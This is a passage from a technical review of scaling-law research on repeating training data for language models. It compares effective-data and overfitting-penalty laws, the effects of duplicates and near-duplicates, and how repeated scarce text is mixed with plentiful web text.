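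The team describes the results of the exact and approximate versions as similar. That is true of the quality of fit, but these constants have very different implications for heavy repetition:

| Version | Worth of 4 epochs | Worth of 16 epochs | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount on data only | 2.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Both discounts, approximate form | 3.7 | 10.6 | 16.4 |
| Both discounts, exact series | 3.9 | 14.8 | 96 |

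This is probably because many of the runs combined a large number of epochs with an oversized model. A higher-than-expected loss can then be attributed to either one, and fitting with the exact series attributes more of it to model size. Any forecast that uses a ceiling of 16 therefore relies on a rough guess.

An independent check supports this conclusion. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) refitted several formulas to the released runs, which they describe as the only public set for language models with repeated data. They held back the tenth of the runs with the most compute and predicted them from the rest. The typical error was about 8% with the effective-data law and 9% with the unmodified Chinchilla formula. Bryant and Liu were promoting their own formula, which did better, but their comparison suggests that the 2023 law describes the runs it was fitted to better than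 it extrapolates.

### Why "four epochs are free" goes too far

The abstract of the study's journal version reports "negligible changes to loss" from training on repeated data for up to four epochs, compared with training on new data "for a fixed compute budget." Repetition can therefore nearly match the result of buying or collecting additional text three times the size of the original dataset, but four passes still use four times as much compute as one. People often leave out this condition and cite the study for the claim that a developer can repeat data four times with no drawback.

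The evidence also covers a narrow range. The four-epoch runs in the fixed-compute experiments used 14, 21 and 44 billion unique tokens and models of 2.8 to 8.7 billion parameters, always with about 20 processed tokens per parameter. DeepSeek's largest 2026 model used about 1,000 times as much compute as the largest of these runs, and 670 tokens per active parameter. Four epochs could be too high or too low a figure for such models. Chai and Xiong found that models tolerate more epochs when they train on more tokens per parameter, so four would be a cautious number for today's overtrained models. The journal version also mentions that the StarCoder 2 code models later succeeded with repeated data in the trillion-token range.

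Training settings may also matter. Muennighoff and colleagues kept most of them at common values, but they expect that a higher learning rate, for example, would make returns diminish sooner. They also repeated every document equally often, which most production runs don't do.

### Runs in which loss went up

Under the law, each extra epoch adds a positive amount to D′, so the predicted loss can flatten but never rise. Several of the team's own runs contradict this. In models that repeated their data 44 times, loss rose partway through training, and the law greatly underestimates their final loss. On 100 million tokens, models of 14, 44 and 83 million parameters got worse at around 200 epochs and then improved again with more training, a pattern known as double descent. Oversized models did badly even without repetition. After one pass over 100 million tokens, models with more than 2 billion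 parameters had a clearly higher loss than models with 200 million to 1 billion.

Muennighoff and colleagues knew about this and removed most such runs before fitting. They also tried a version of the law whose exponents shrink with repetition, which allows loss to eventually rise. Fitted to 296 runs, including the harmful ones, this version predicted that returns would diminish much more slowly than they did, so the team rejected it. They defended the simpler law on the practical grounds that a developer can stop training when the loss stops falling, or choose a smaller model. They also suspected that stronger regularisation (techniques that discourage memorisation) would make the loss level off instead of rising.

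That defence is reasonable for a developer who can monitor a run and stop it. It is weaker for planning, because a developer has to choose the model size and usually the length of the run in advance, and the law does not predict where harm begins. For example, the 50-epoch row in the table for 1.34 trillion tokens lies beyond the 44 epochs at which the team's own large models failed. Lovelace and colleagues argue that a law for repeated data has to capture overfitting, and several later laws include a term for it.

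### Code and looser filters

A developer who is short of text can also train on code. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced between 10% and 90% of the C4 text with Python, keeping the total at 84 billion tokens, and tested the resulting 4.2-billion-parameter models on the same 19 language tasks. The average score was 22.1 without code, 23.8 with 50% code and 19.3 with 90% code. They concluded that code can double the supply of useful tokens, even for a developer who only cares about ordinary language.

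Much of the gain in the average came from bAbI, a set of puzzles about tracking where people and objects are, on which the score rose from 0 without added code to 23 with it. C4 itself contains almost no code. Scores also improved on two tasks that involve writing text from structured data, but the score on COPA, a test of everyday cause and effect, fell from 59 to 50. With bAbI excluded, the average hardly changed between no code and half code, although for the 2.8-billion-parameter model it fell from 22.0 to 20.1. Half code therefore seems to be close to the most that can be used without lowering this average at one model size, and too much at another.

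When less than half of the intended text is available, repetition works better than filling the whole gap with code. With a quarter of the text, the model trained for four epochs scored 22.8, while the models with 70% and 80% code scored 22.0 and 20.8. The team suggests combining the methods by doubling the data with code and then training for four epochs, which gives eight times as many training tokens. They expect this to work as well as eight times as much unique data, but that estimate multiplies the results of two separate experiments and leaves out the small discount on repeated tokens.

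Looser filtering also provides more text, but its effect depends on the filter. One filter the team tested kept the quarter of documents most predictable to a small model trained on Wikipedia. This reduced 178 billion tokens of C4 to 44 billion, which the team repeated for almost two epochs. The 4.2-billion-parameter model scored 25.3, compared with an average of 22.2 for unfiltered text, so at this size a second pass over selected documents was better than a first pass over the rest. The filter made no difference at 2.8 billion parameters.

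Strict deduplication was less useful on C4. Removing every document that shared 100 characters with another left only 21 billion tokens, and a model trained on these for four epochs scored 20.5. On the noisier OSCAR data, both filters helped. The team recommends strict filtering only for noisy datasets, and repeating data and adding code to increase the supply. Each filtered result comes from a single model, so the smaller differences may be noise. But the gain from selecting documents fits what the Olmo team later found when it repeated its best web pages and dropped its worst.

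## Experiments in which further repetition raises loss

A formula that discounts repeated tokens can describe a run that has stopped improving, but not one that is getting worse. Several teams have trained models well past the point where repetition starts to raise loss on new text. They agree that a larger model reaches this point after fewer epochs on the same text. They give conflicting advice on how to divide compute, partly because their experiments held different variables fixed.

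### Larger models overfit sooner

*To Repeat or Not To Repeat* (Xue, Fu and colleagues, 2023) came out in May 2023, the same month as the study by Muennighoff and colleagues, and reported more pessimistic results. Xue, Fu and colleagues trained T5 models, which learn by filling in hidden stretches of text, with 247 million, 783 million and 2.8 billion parameters. Every run processed about 34 billion tokens of C4, but the number of unique tokens varied: 34 billion seen once, 537 million seen 64 times, or 134 million seen 256 times.

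Repetition made the models worse, especially the largest. The 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on 134 million unique tokens did worse than the 783-million-parameter model trained on 537 million, although it used more compute. The smallest model still did fairly well after 256 epochs. Its accuracy at predicting hidden tokens fell from 64.6% to 61.7%, and after further training on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, it scored 88.1 instead of 90.0.

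A larger model has more parameters and does more arithmetic per token, so the team varied these separately. Using a mixture-of-experts design to double the parameters at similar compute made overfitting worse, and using the same layers twice to halve them made it milder. Quadrupling the arithmetic without adding parameters caused no clear increase in overfitting. A sparse model with 701 million parameters overfitted almost exactly like a dense one with 784 million, while using 39% of the compute. This suggests that a sparse model's total parameters, not its active ones, determine how soon repetition does harm.

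Xue and colleagues also found that using higher-quality text did not reduce the degradation. Models that repeated Wikipedia lost 2.3 points on SQuAD, compared with 1.9 for models that repeated C4. The degradation disappeared when the dataset had four times as many unique tokens and the number of passes stayed the same. How many times a dataset can be repeated without harm therefore depends on its size.

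These results don't contradict the finding that training for four epochs does little harm, since 64 and 256 epochs are far more than developers normally use. Xue and colleagues expected a smaller gap in more typical cases, such as ten passes over a trillion tokens.

### A penalty term for overfitting

Lovelace and colleagues described this pattern with a scaling law. They trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on FineWeb, a filtered web dataset, for up to 16 epochs. The multi-epoch runs used models of at most 500 million parameters and 50 to 800 million unique tokens. The team fitted the Chinchilla law to the single-epoch runs, then used it to predict the loss of the multi-epoch runs as if every repeated token were new. Measured losses were higher than predicted. The gap grew faster than the number of repeats and was wider for larger models and smaller datasets.

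The simplest version of their law adds this gap as a fourth term:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P(R − 1)N/U.

P is a fitted constant, unrelated to the P* of the effective-data law. In a single pass the new term is zero, which leaves the Chinchilla law. With more epochs, every repeated token still counts in full toward the data term, but it also adds to the penalty. Loss therefore falls at first and rises later. Setting the derivative with respect to R to zero gives the best number of epochs for a given model and dataset:

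R^(1+β) = βB U^(1−β) / (PN).

With the team's constants, doubling the model lowers this number by about 38%, and doubling the dataset raises it by about 32%.

Two richer versions let the penalty grow at other rates. One replaces N/U with (N/U)^κ, where the fitted κ is 1.05, so it hardly differs from the simplest version. The fullest version is

P(R − 1)^δ (N/U^γ)^κ,

with δ = 1.68, κ = 1.35 and γ = 0.64. In this version each further epoch does more damage than the last. For a model of 250 million parameters that makes eight passes over 200 million tokens, it gives a penalty of 0.135, with an uncertainty of 0.014.

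All three versions describe repeated runs much better than the effective-data law does. That law explains 58% of the variation in loss among the team's repeated runs, against 95% for the simplest penalty and 99% for the fullest. The team also refitted the laws to the published C4 runs of Muennighoff and colleagues, which included runs of up to 64 epochs. The advantage was smaller there, with the effective-data law explaining 87% of the variation, against 94% and 96% for the two penalties. Part of the advantage comes from keeping runs with heavy overfitting, many of which the 2023 analysis had removed. The choice of web text made little difference, as the fitted P was only 5% lower on FineWeb-Edu, a much more strictly filtered dataset.

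### Testing the laws against each other

A law can fit existing runs well and still lead to bad choices for new ones. Lovelace and colleagues therefore used three laws to choose a model size and number of epochs for the same text and compute, then trained a model with each choice. The table gives the resulting perplexities, where lower is better.

| Unique tokens; compute | Chinchilla law, repeats counted as fresh | Effective-data law | Fullest penalty law |
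|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million; 5 × 10^18 | 280 million parameters, 12 epochs: 25.31 | 500 million, 7 epochs: 23.91 | 700 million, 5 epochs: 22.90 |
| 500 million; 1 × 10^19 | 390 million, 8 epochs: 18.95 | 550 million, 6 epochs: 18.65 | 700 million, 5 epochs: 18.48 |
| 500 million; 2 × 10^19 | 700 million, 10 epochs: 20.44 | 950 million, 7 epochs: 19.34 | 2.2 billion, 3 epochs: 17.73 |

The penalty law's choice, a larger model trained for fewer epochs, had the lower loss each time. The gap to the effective-data law's choice was large in the last row, at 0.087, but only 0.009 in the middle row. The table also shows that a 700-million-parameter model trained on 500 million unique tokens was clearly worse after ten epochs than after five, despite twice the compute. Its perplexity was 18.48 after five epochs and 20.44 after ten.

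The team also measured how well the models predicted the correct answers to 19 language tasks. The models chosen using the penalty law had the best averages, but these results are too noisy to add much evidence. When the team trained the 700-million-parameter, five-epoch model a second time, its perplexity barely changed, but its task average moved from 1.30 to 1.36 bits per byte. Most of the differences between the laws are no larger than this 0.06-bit change.

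In these tests, the penalty law gave better choices than two rivals, though not necessarily the best possible ones. Its recommendations also failed at a slightly larger compute budget. For 500 million tokens and 3 × 10^19 operations, its recommendation of 5 billion parameters and two epochs gave a perplexity of 18.16, worse than the 17.73 reached with two thirds of the compute. Stronger weight decay, a technique that keeps parameters small, removed this reversal.

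The simplest penalty shows why additional compute eventually becomes a problem. Compute is C = 6NRU, so N = C/(6RU), and the penalty becomes

P × C/(6U²) × (1 − 1/R).

With the text and compute fixed, the developer can change only the last factor, which is zero for one epoch, 0.5 for two, 0.75 for four and 0.9 for ten. The penalty grows in proportion to compute, while the benefits of more parameters and more training keep shrinking. Beyond some compute budget, it is therefore best to train a larger model for fewer epochs.

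In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) extrapolated the fullest penalty law to much larger compute budgets. For 100 million unique tokens, the predicted loss is lowest at around 10^18 operations. It then rises, even when each budget is split optimally between model size and epochs, until the best split under the law is a single epoch with an enormous model. For large datasets, the predicted loss keeps falling as the budget grows. Baron, Berman and colleagues attribute the rise for the small dataset partly to training settings that Lovelace and colleagues kept the same for every run.

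### Why the new advice reverses the old

Muennighoff and colleagues advised developers with limited text to increase epochs faster than parameters, which leads to smaller models than the Chinchilla rule gives. Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to the basic constants in the 2023 study's scaling law, which came from DeepMind's runs rather than that study's own. Both sets of runs used C4, but they differed in tokeniser, text preparation and training code.

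The borrowed constants explain 71% of the variation among the 29 single-epoch runs of the 2023 study, while refitted constants explain 99%. Since these runs contain no repetition, a suitable Chinchilla law should have described them well. The poor fit is probably also why the 2023 law predicted losses that were clearly too low for the study's two large test models.

The error affected the advice through the discount on parameters. Replacing the borrowed constants with refitted ones raises the fitted P* from 5.3 to 3,294, which removes this discount for any realistic model. A further epoch is still worth less than fresh text, but additional parameters keep their full value, so the same law favours larger models and fewer epochs.

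This account of the fitted law is convincing, but it leaves one result unexplained. In the one large test of the 2023 advice, with 25 billion unique tokens, the smaller model trained for more epochs and reached a loss 0.017 lower than the larger model's. With the constants Lovelace and colleagues fitted to the C4 runs, their law predicts nearly a tie, with the larger model ahead by about 0.003. This is only one pair of runs, but they used over 300 times as much compute as the largest test of the penalty law.

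### Two ways to measure what a repeated token is worth

Chai and Xiong measured the effect of repetition directly instead of relying on borrowed constants. They point out that a run that makes R passes over U unique tokens can sensibly be compared with two single-pass runs. Comparing it with a single pass over the same U tokens, which takes less compute, shows what a developer with no more text gains by continuing to train. Comparing it with a single pass over D = RU fresh tokens, which takes the same compute, shows what the developer loses by not having more text.

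The first comparison gives the value of a repeated token, η. Let U_eq be the amount of fresh text that would have produced the same loss in one pass. Then

η = (U_eq − U)/(D − U).

An η of 1 means that repeated tokens were as good as fresh ones, and 0 means that they added nothing. In one run, a model with 59 million parameters made two passes over 25 billion tokens and did as well as it would have with 46.2 billion fresh ones. The second pass added the equivalent of 21.2 billion fresh tokens, so η was 0.85. Because loss falls slowly with data, a small change in loss can shift the estimate a lot. Here, a change of 0.002 bits per byte, about as much as loss can vary between repeats of the same run, could lower η to 0.63 or raise it to 1.12.

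The main experiment consisted of 175 runs on Common Crawl text, covering five model sizes from 23 million to 361 million parameters, 5 to 300 tokens processed per parameter, and 1 to 16 epochs. Each size had its own series of single-epoch runs, so the team could read U_eq from measured losses without a fitted law.

In every case, text repeated in a second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as fresh text. The value of further epochs fell at a rate that depended on how long the model trained relative to its size. At 5 tokens per parameter, the average value of all repeated tokens fell from about 0.9 after two epochs to zero or less after eight. At 300 tokens per parameter, it was still about 0.65 after eight epochs.

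A negative value means that the model ended up worse than it was after one pass. This happened in 21 of the 80 repeated runs that the team could compare with a single-epoch run on the same amount of text. In the worst case, loss was 3.21 bits per byte higher. An effective-data law that gives each repeated token a value between 0 and 1 cannot describe such runs, because the highest loss it can predict is the single-epoch loss. Across all 175 runs, the typical error was 13% for an effective-data law and 3% for a law with an added penalty.

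The second comparison gives the cost of repetition, ΔL, which is the difference in loss from an equally long run on fresh text. Almost all of its variation followed a single quantity:

ΔL ≈ 0.0203 z^1.07 bits per byte, where z = (R − 1)N/U.

Here N includes the embeddings, the table that assigns a list of numbers to each token. They make up 53% of the smallest model, so leaving them out would create a false effect of model size. Chai and Xiong's formula is close to the simplest penalty of Lovelace and colleagues, although the two teams used different datasets, tokenisers and optimisers. Chai and Xiong's coefficient is roughly two and a half times as large in the same units. One likely reason is that they used no weight decay, while Lovelace and colleagues used a standard amount in their main runs.

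### When repeated tokens fall to half value

Combining value and cost gives a convenient summary number. Chai and Xiong define the critical epoch count, R_c, as the number of epochs at which repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones on average. Their measurements follow

R_c ≈ 2.7 (D/N)^0.24.

Further repetition starts to raise loss after four to five epochs for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. This threshold barely depends on model size. It rises with the number of tokens per parameter because the harm from repetition shrinks faster than the benefit that fresh text would have brought.

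The effective-data formula of Muennighoff and colleagues puts the half-value point much later, at around 25 epochs. The estimates differ partly because Muennighoff and colleagues attribute some of the damage to oversized models, while Chai and Xiong attribute all of it to the repeated tokens.

A half-value point of about five epochs is also compatible with the finding that four epochs give almost the same loss as fresh data, because loss responds so weakly to the amount of data. If η is 0.6, four epochs are worth 2.8 epochs of fresh text, a shortfall of 30%. Yet for a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the formula gives an increase in loss of only about 0.012 bits per byte, or roughly 1%. Muennighoff and colleagues measured 0.5% in a much larger model. The difference in loss is small enough to reassure a developer deciding whether to continue training, but the 30% shortfall is more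 relevant to estimating how much new text repetition can replace.

### What each experiment held fixed

The studies seem to disagree about whether larger models tolerate less repetition. The answer depends on whether the dataset grows along with the model.

Chai and Xiong tested the first case by training eight models, with 14 million to 2 billion parameters, on the same 1 billion unique tokens. For the five larger models, loss began to rise within 32 epochs. The table shows the epoch at which loss was lowest, alongside a calculation for the same models from Lovelace and colleagues' fullest penalty law.

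| Parameters | Best number of epochs, measured | Best number from the penalty law | Lowest measured loss (bits per byte) | Loss after 32 epochs compared with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 127 million | 15.3 | 16 | 1.015 | 0.087 lower |
| 252 million | 7.9 | 11 | 0.999 | 0.056 lower |
| 511 million | 5.8 | 6.9 | 0.993 | 0.009 lower |
| 1 billion | 4.1 | 4.6 | 0.979 | 0.191 higher |
| 2 billion | 3.6 | 3.1 | 0.964 | 0.496 higher |

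The two columns of epoch counts agree closely, even though neither team used the other's runs. This may be partly luck, because the teams count parameters differently and used different amounts of weight decay. For the three smallest models, with 14 to 59 million parameters, loss did not clearly rise even after 64 epochs. For the others, the best number of epochs was roughly 4.5 (U/N)^0.51, so a model four times as large should train for about half as many epochs.

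When the dataset grows with the model, this trend nearly disappears. Chai and Xiong trained seven models, from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters, on 2.5 unique tokens per parameter. On Common Crawl, the best number of epochs stayed between 3.7 and 4.4. On code from GitHub, it fell slightly, from 3.1 to 2.5.

The quantity z explains both results. It grows in proportion to N when U is fixed, but when U/N is fixed, it changes only because embeddings make up a smaller share of larger models. The table shows the same reasoning applied to the other experiments.

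| Experiment | Held fixed as models grew | Effect of model size on z | Observed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | Unique tokens | Rises in proportion | Larger models degrade more |
| Chai and Xiong, 1 billion unique tokens | Unique tokens | Rises in proportion | Best number of epochs falls from 15 to 4 |
| Chai and Xiong, 2.5 unique tokens per parameter | Unique tokens per parameter | Falls slightly | Best number of epochs stays near 4 on web text |
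| Muennighoff and colleagues, fixed-compute runs | About 20 processed tokens per parameter | Nearly constant | Four epochs cost little at 2.8 to 8.7 billion parameters |

The amount of repetition also differed enormously. If a developer keeps the total number of processed tokens fixed and repeats a smaller dataset to reach it, then U = D/R and

z = R(R − 1)/(D/N).

At 20 processed tokens per parameter, z is 0.6 for four epochs, 9 for 14 and 95 for 44, so the penalty for repetition rises roughly with the square of the number of epochs. This fits the fixed-compute runs of Muennighoff and colleagues, which went well with four epochs and badly with 44. In the runs of Xue and colleagues with 134 million unique tokens, z was about 470 for the smallest model and 5,300 for the largest. The penalty formula would predict absurdly high losses there, so the direction of the trend transfers to T5 models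 trained to predict hidden words, but the formula's constants don't.

### Three rules for dividing compute

Each of the three main studies gives a rule for spending more compute on a fixed amount of text.

| Study | How to spend more compute | What happens at large budgets | Direct tests of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | Increase epochs faster than parameters | Returns shrink toward zero, but loss never rises | One pair of runs at 9.3 × 10^21 operations |
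| Lovelace and colleagues | Increase both at first, then enlarge the model and reduce epochs | The best number of epochs falls back toward one | Three comparisons with rival laws, up to 2 × 10^19 operations |
| Chai and Xiong | Increase both about equally, each roughly as the square root of compute | Loss stops improving near R_c | None: the rule comes from a fitted surface |

Over the first few epochs, ignoring the harm from repetition and following the rule for fresh text raises loss very little. Chai and Xiong calculated that a developer who did this would choose a model up to a fifth too small and get a loss at most 0.002 bits per byte higher than necessary, as long as compute stayed below the point where loss stops improving.

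The rules differ much more beyond that point. According to Chai and Xiong's fitted surface, a developer with 1 billion unique tokens gets the lowest loss from 297 million parameters and 5.6 epochs, at about 10^19 operations, and any further compute raises the loss. But in their own runs on 1 billion tokens, the lowest loss in the table above, 0.964, came from a 2-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs with almost five times as much compute. The surface failed to predict this because it was fitted to runs with at most 361 million parameters and at least 5 processed tokens per parameter, whereas the 2-billion-parameter model had two. Chai and Xiong acknowledge that such models might bring further gains. When they compared runs of similar compute on the same 1 billion tokens, the best model size grew as C^0.70, where C is compute, so the best number of epochs grew only as C^0.30.

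At this scale, the evidence therefore supports Lovelace and colleagues' claim that once a small model has made several passes over the data, compute is better used on a larger model with fewer passes. It is less clear that their law correctly predicts the turning point, given the disappointing 5-billion-parameter run. The only test with tens of billions of unique tokens also supports the opposite conclusion about model size and passes.

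All three rules leave out the price of text. Bryant and Liu's law, which also allows for overfitting, can include it alongside the cost of compute. As text becomes more expensive, the cheapest way to reach a given loss shifts toward smaller datasets and more epochs, so a developer may have good reason to repeat text even when more is for sale.

### Larger models and longer training

Nobody has published experiments of this kind at the scale of current frontier models, and the laws give different predictions for that scale. If a developer makes both the model and the dataset ten times larger, z and therefore the penalty stay the same under Chai and Xiong's law. Under the fullest law of Lovelace and colleagues, the penalty roughly triples, because the fitted γ of 0.64 gives additional text less weight than additional parameters. With strong weight decay, the same team found a γ of about 1.04,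 and the increase disappears. The difference between the predictions is modest over the range that either team tested, but very large when they are extrapolated a thousandfold or more to a frontier model.

The studies also disagree about models that train on many tokens per parameter, as most current models do. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on Dolma 3, the dataset behind Olmo 3. They kept the effective-data formula but let the constant R* vary:

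R* = K (U/N)^−0.42 N^−0.41.

Both exponents are negative, so repeated tokens lose value faster when a model is larger and when it has more text for its size. At 20 unique tokens per parameter, R* is about 4 for a model with 600 million parameters and about 2 for one with 3 billion. When R* is 2, repeating a dataset without limit is worth no more than fresh text three times the size of that dataset, compared with a limit of 16 times under the 2023 law.

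Chai and Xiong found the opposite trend for tokens per parameter and suggest two explanations. The first is that Qin and colleagues inferred the value of repeated tokens from a fitted law, so small errors in the fit can cause large errors in the estimate. When Chai and Xiong applied that method to their own runs, the rising trend disappeared and no consistent trend replaced it. The second is that Qin and colleagues tuned weight decay for their runs. Chai and Xiong's direct measurements seem more trustworthy, but they come from models trained without weight decay, and almost every developer uses it. It is therefore too early to conclude that heavily trained models tolerate more epochs.

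For sparse models, it is also unclear whether to estimate R_c from active or total parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 670 tokens per active parameter, which would put R_c at about 13 epochs, although this is outside the range of the measurements. Counting all its parameters gives 21 tokens per parameter and an R_c of less than 6. The experiments of Xue and colleagues support the lower figure.

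These laws can fail when extrapolated to smaller datasets. Chai and Xiong fitted a surface to models trained on at least 1 billion unique tokens and applied it to datasets 5 to 20 times smaller. The surface predicted that 12 epochs would be clearly better than one. In the actual runs, 12 epochs were worse than one for both model sizes and both kinds of text tested.

### The order and source of repeated text

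Two runs with the same model size, number of unique tokens and number of epochs can end with very different losses if they repeat the data in different orders. Chai and Xiong divided 1 billion tokens into blocks and compared three ways of repeating them. Making complete passes over the dataset worked well, and shuffling the blocks in each pass changed the loss by less than 0.01 bits per byte. Repeating each block several times in a row before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte.

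This result also shows that a common test for overfitting, which compares a model's loss on its training text with its loss on new text, can mislead. For a model with 511 million parameters trained for eight epochs, repeating each block in a row reduced the difference from 0.10 to 0.005 bits per byte. That would normally look like an improvement, but the model was worse on new text. By the end of training, it had presumably forgotten much of what it saw early on.

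The effect of repetition also depends on the kind of text. Chai and Xiong trained a 59-million-parameter model separately on 200 million tokens from each of seven sources. All seven models improved for at least four epochs. After 16 epochs, the model trained on GitHub code was 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest loss, while the one trained on books had not got worse. In general, loss rose more for text with a less varied vocabulary, as measured by how evenly it uses different tokens. The correlation was −0.89, though it is based on seven sources and one small model.

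Code is among the text that developers repeat most, because good code is scarce. The two to three passes over code in Beam and Olmo 3 are probably safe, because the best number of epochs for GitHub code was between 2.5 and 3.1 even when models had only 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, and it should be higher for models with more unique tokens per parameter. But a developer who is short of code can repeat it fewer times than results on ordinary web text would suggest.

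## Experiments that repeat only part of the training data

The repetition laws in the previous sections describe datasets in which every document appears equally often. In real training runs, some documents appear many times by accident, because people copy web pages and the software that removes copies misses some. Developers also repeat scarce text, such as good code, on purpose. In both cases most of the tokens are not repeated, and the results differ a lot from those of repeating the whole dataset.

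### Duplicates that survive cleaning

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues ran the early experiments on accidental duplicates in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022). In their main runs, 90% of the training tokens were fresh and 10% came from a small subset repeated many times. They varied the size of this subset, so the 10% could be 1% of the data repeated 10 times or 0.01% repeated 1,000 times.

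Repetition did severe damage at intermediate numbers of repeats, but little when the repeats were few or very many. A model with 800 million parameters that saw 0.1% of its data 100 times, so that repeats made up about a tenth of its training tokens, reached about the same loss as a model half its size. By the corrected Chinchilla fit, halving such a model raises loss by about 0.105, while removing a tenth of its 100 billion tokens raises it by only 0.008. Deleting the repeated tokens would therefore have done much less harm than training on them.

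The team suspects that repetition does the most harm when a model can memorise the repeated subset but needs a large share of its capacity to do so. A tiny subset takes up little capacity, and a model cannot memorise a large subset that it sees only a few times. The measurements fit this explanation, because the damage was greatest around the point where loss on the repeated text approached zero.

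Held-out loss also understated some of the harm. Hernandez and colleagues tested copying by giving models the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* 11 times in a row. When 3% of the training data was repeated the most harmful number of times, held-out loss matched that of a model with 1.15 times fewer parameters, but loss on the copying test matched that of a model with three times fewer. The damage to copying matters because models rely on copying to use information in a prompt.

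All of these models processed 100 billion tokens, which is 125 tokens per parameter for the 800-million-parameter model but more than 60,000 for one with 1.5 million parameters. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with training lengths that grow with the model. They trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on 5 to 80 tokens per parameter, again taking 10% of the tokens from a repeated subset. They removed duplicates from the dataset beforehand, mixed the copies randomly into the fresh text, and tried repeat counts of up to 20,000.

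Loss again peaked at an intermediate count, between 1.0% and 4.2% above the loss without repetition. To express this as wasted compute, the team fitted a curve to six runs without repetition at 20 tokens per parameter:

L = 2.365 + 664,700/C^0.317.

The curve shows how much compute a run on fresh text would have needed to reach any measured loss. Without repetition, the largest model should reach a loss of about 2.93. With the most harmful number of repeats, it reached about 3.01, which a run on fresh text reaches with two thirds of the compute. Deleting the repeated tokens would have reduced the compute by about a tenth.

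In the table, the repeat counts and subset sizes come from the team's fitted trend for 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Most harmful repeat count | Size of repeated subset | Compute lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 million | 1,360 | 50,000 tokens | 19% |
| 93 million | 520 | 360,000 tokens | 21% |
| 153 million | 320 | 950,000 tokens | 26% |
| 344 million | 150 | 4.7 million tokens | 33% |

The most harmful number of repeats is almost inversely proportional to model size, scaling as N^−0.96, and barely depends on how long the model trains. For 800 million parameters, the trend gives about 65 repeats, reasonably close to the 100 that Hernandez and colleagues found with different data and a different architecture. The percentages in the last column are less certain, because a curve with three constants was fitted to only six runs. The peak seems to be a general effect of duplicated samples,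 since Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced it in a simple regression model.

These results also limit how far the laws for whole datasets apply. When the repeated share stays at 10%, a higher repeat count means a smaller subset, so the quantity z for that subset keeps rising. If the penalty grew with z, the loss would keep rising too, but the measured loss rose and then fell.

The trend would be alarming if it held for large models, because the most harmful count would be about seven for 8 billion parameters and two for 30 billion. Developers deliberately repeat their best text about that many times. Hernandez and colleagues got a similar prediction from their own runs, but they expected less harm in practice because large models train on more than 100 billion tokens. An experiment by Muennighoff and colleagues is also direct evidence against severe harm at such low counts. When they repeated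 all of the text four times for a model with 8.7 billion parameters, loss rose by only 0.5%. Repeating a tenth of the text four times should hardly do more harm. Beyond about 60 billion parameters, the trend gives a most harmful count below one, which is meaningless.

### Near-duplicates and model size

Deduplication software mostly looks for matching strings of text, so it does not remove a translation or a news story rewritten by another outlet. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, argue that such near-duplicates act more like exact copies as models become more capable.

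Their evidence comes from gradients. A document's gradient is the list of changes to the model's parameters that would most quickly lower the loss on that document. If two documents' gradients point in the same direction, training on one has much the same effect as training on the other. The team took 1,000 English web documents and altered each in several ways, such as by translating it into Chinese, French or German, deleting 5% of its words, or capitalising every other letter. They compared the gradients of the original and altered versions.

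In the weakest models, for several kinds of alteration, the gradients of a document and its altered version were no more similar than those of two unrelated English documents. These models responded mainly to language and capitalization. In stronger models, the gradients of originals and their altered versions were consistently more similar than those of unrelated documents.

Larger datasets also contain more near-duplicates. Kazdan and colleagues converted about 190 million documents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measured how similar each document was to its closest neighbour. Similarity rose with the size of the collection along a smooth power law up to about 1 million documents, and much faster beyond 10 million. In a collection written entirely by language models, the faster rise began at about a tenth of that size.

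The team combined the two effects in a formula for the number of effectively independent documents. If a model trains on n documents that cover K distinct meanings, then

n_eff = n/(1 + ρ(n − 1)/K),

where ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar the gradients are for documents with the same meaning. Suppose that n and K are both 100 million. A weak model with ρ = 0.1 gets the equivalent of 91 million independent documents, and a stronger one with ρ = 0.5 gets 67 million from the same dataset. However long training continues, the number cannot exceed K/ρ.

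It is much less clear how much near-duplicates harm training in practice. The team lacked the resources to train models large enough to recognise near-duplicates, so they used exact copies as a stand-in. They trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on documents drawn at random from pools of 100,000 to 100 million. Small pools hardly affected the smallest models but raised loss increasingly as model size grew. The percentage increase in loss followed aC^β/K^γ, where C is training compute and K is the pool size. Because γ was close to 1, halving the pool roughly doubled the increase.

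Kazdan and colleagues interpret the rise with compute partly as a sign that larger models are more sensitive to meaning. That seems doubtful for this experiment, because exact copies have identical gradients in a model of any size. Larger models also trained on more documents, so they repeated each pool more often, and larger models had already overfit sooner in the whole-dataset experiments. The gradient measurements are good evidence that near-duplicates become more redundant. But a translation is still far from an exact copy, even if it resembles its original more than an unrelated page does, and it may teach the model a good deal about the other language.

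### Scarce text in a larger mixture

Deliberately repeating part of the training data makes sense when that part is more useful than the rest. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) studied this in more than 2,000 training runs with models of 101 to 805 million parameters. Each run mixed a small "target" dataset, such as German, Swahili or mathematical text, with general web text that never ran out. The team measured loss on new text from the target domain.

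If a share h of all D training tokens comes from a target dataset with U unique tokens, the model sees the target data

R = hD/U

times. A small share gives the model too little German to learn from, and a large one makes it overfit. In the German experiments, the best number of passes rose with the training budget and reached 15 to 20, far above the usual advice of four for a whole dataset. With 50 million German tokens, the best share was 9.5% for the 101-million-parameter model and 1.9% for one with 539 million. The larger model trained on about five times as many tokens, so both shares work out to around 20 passes.

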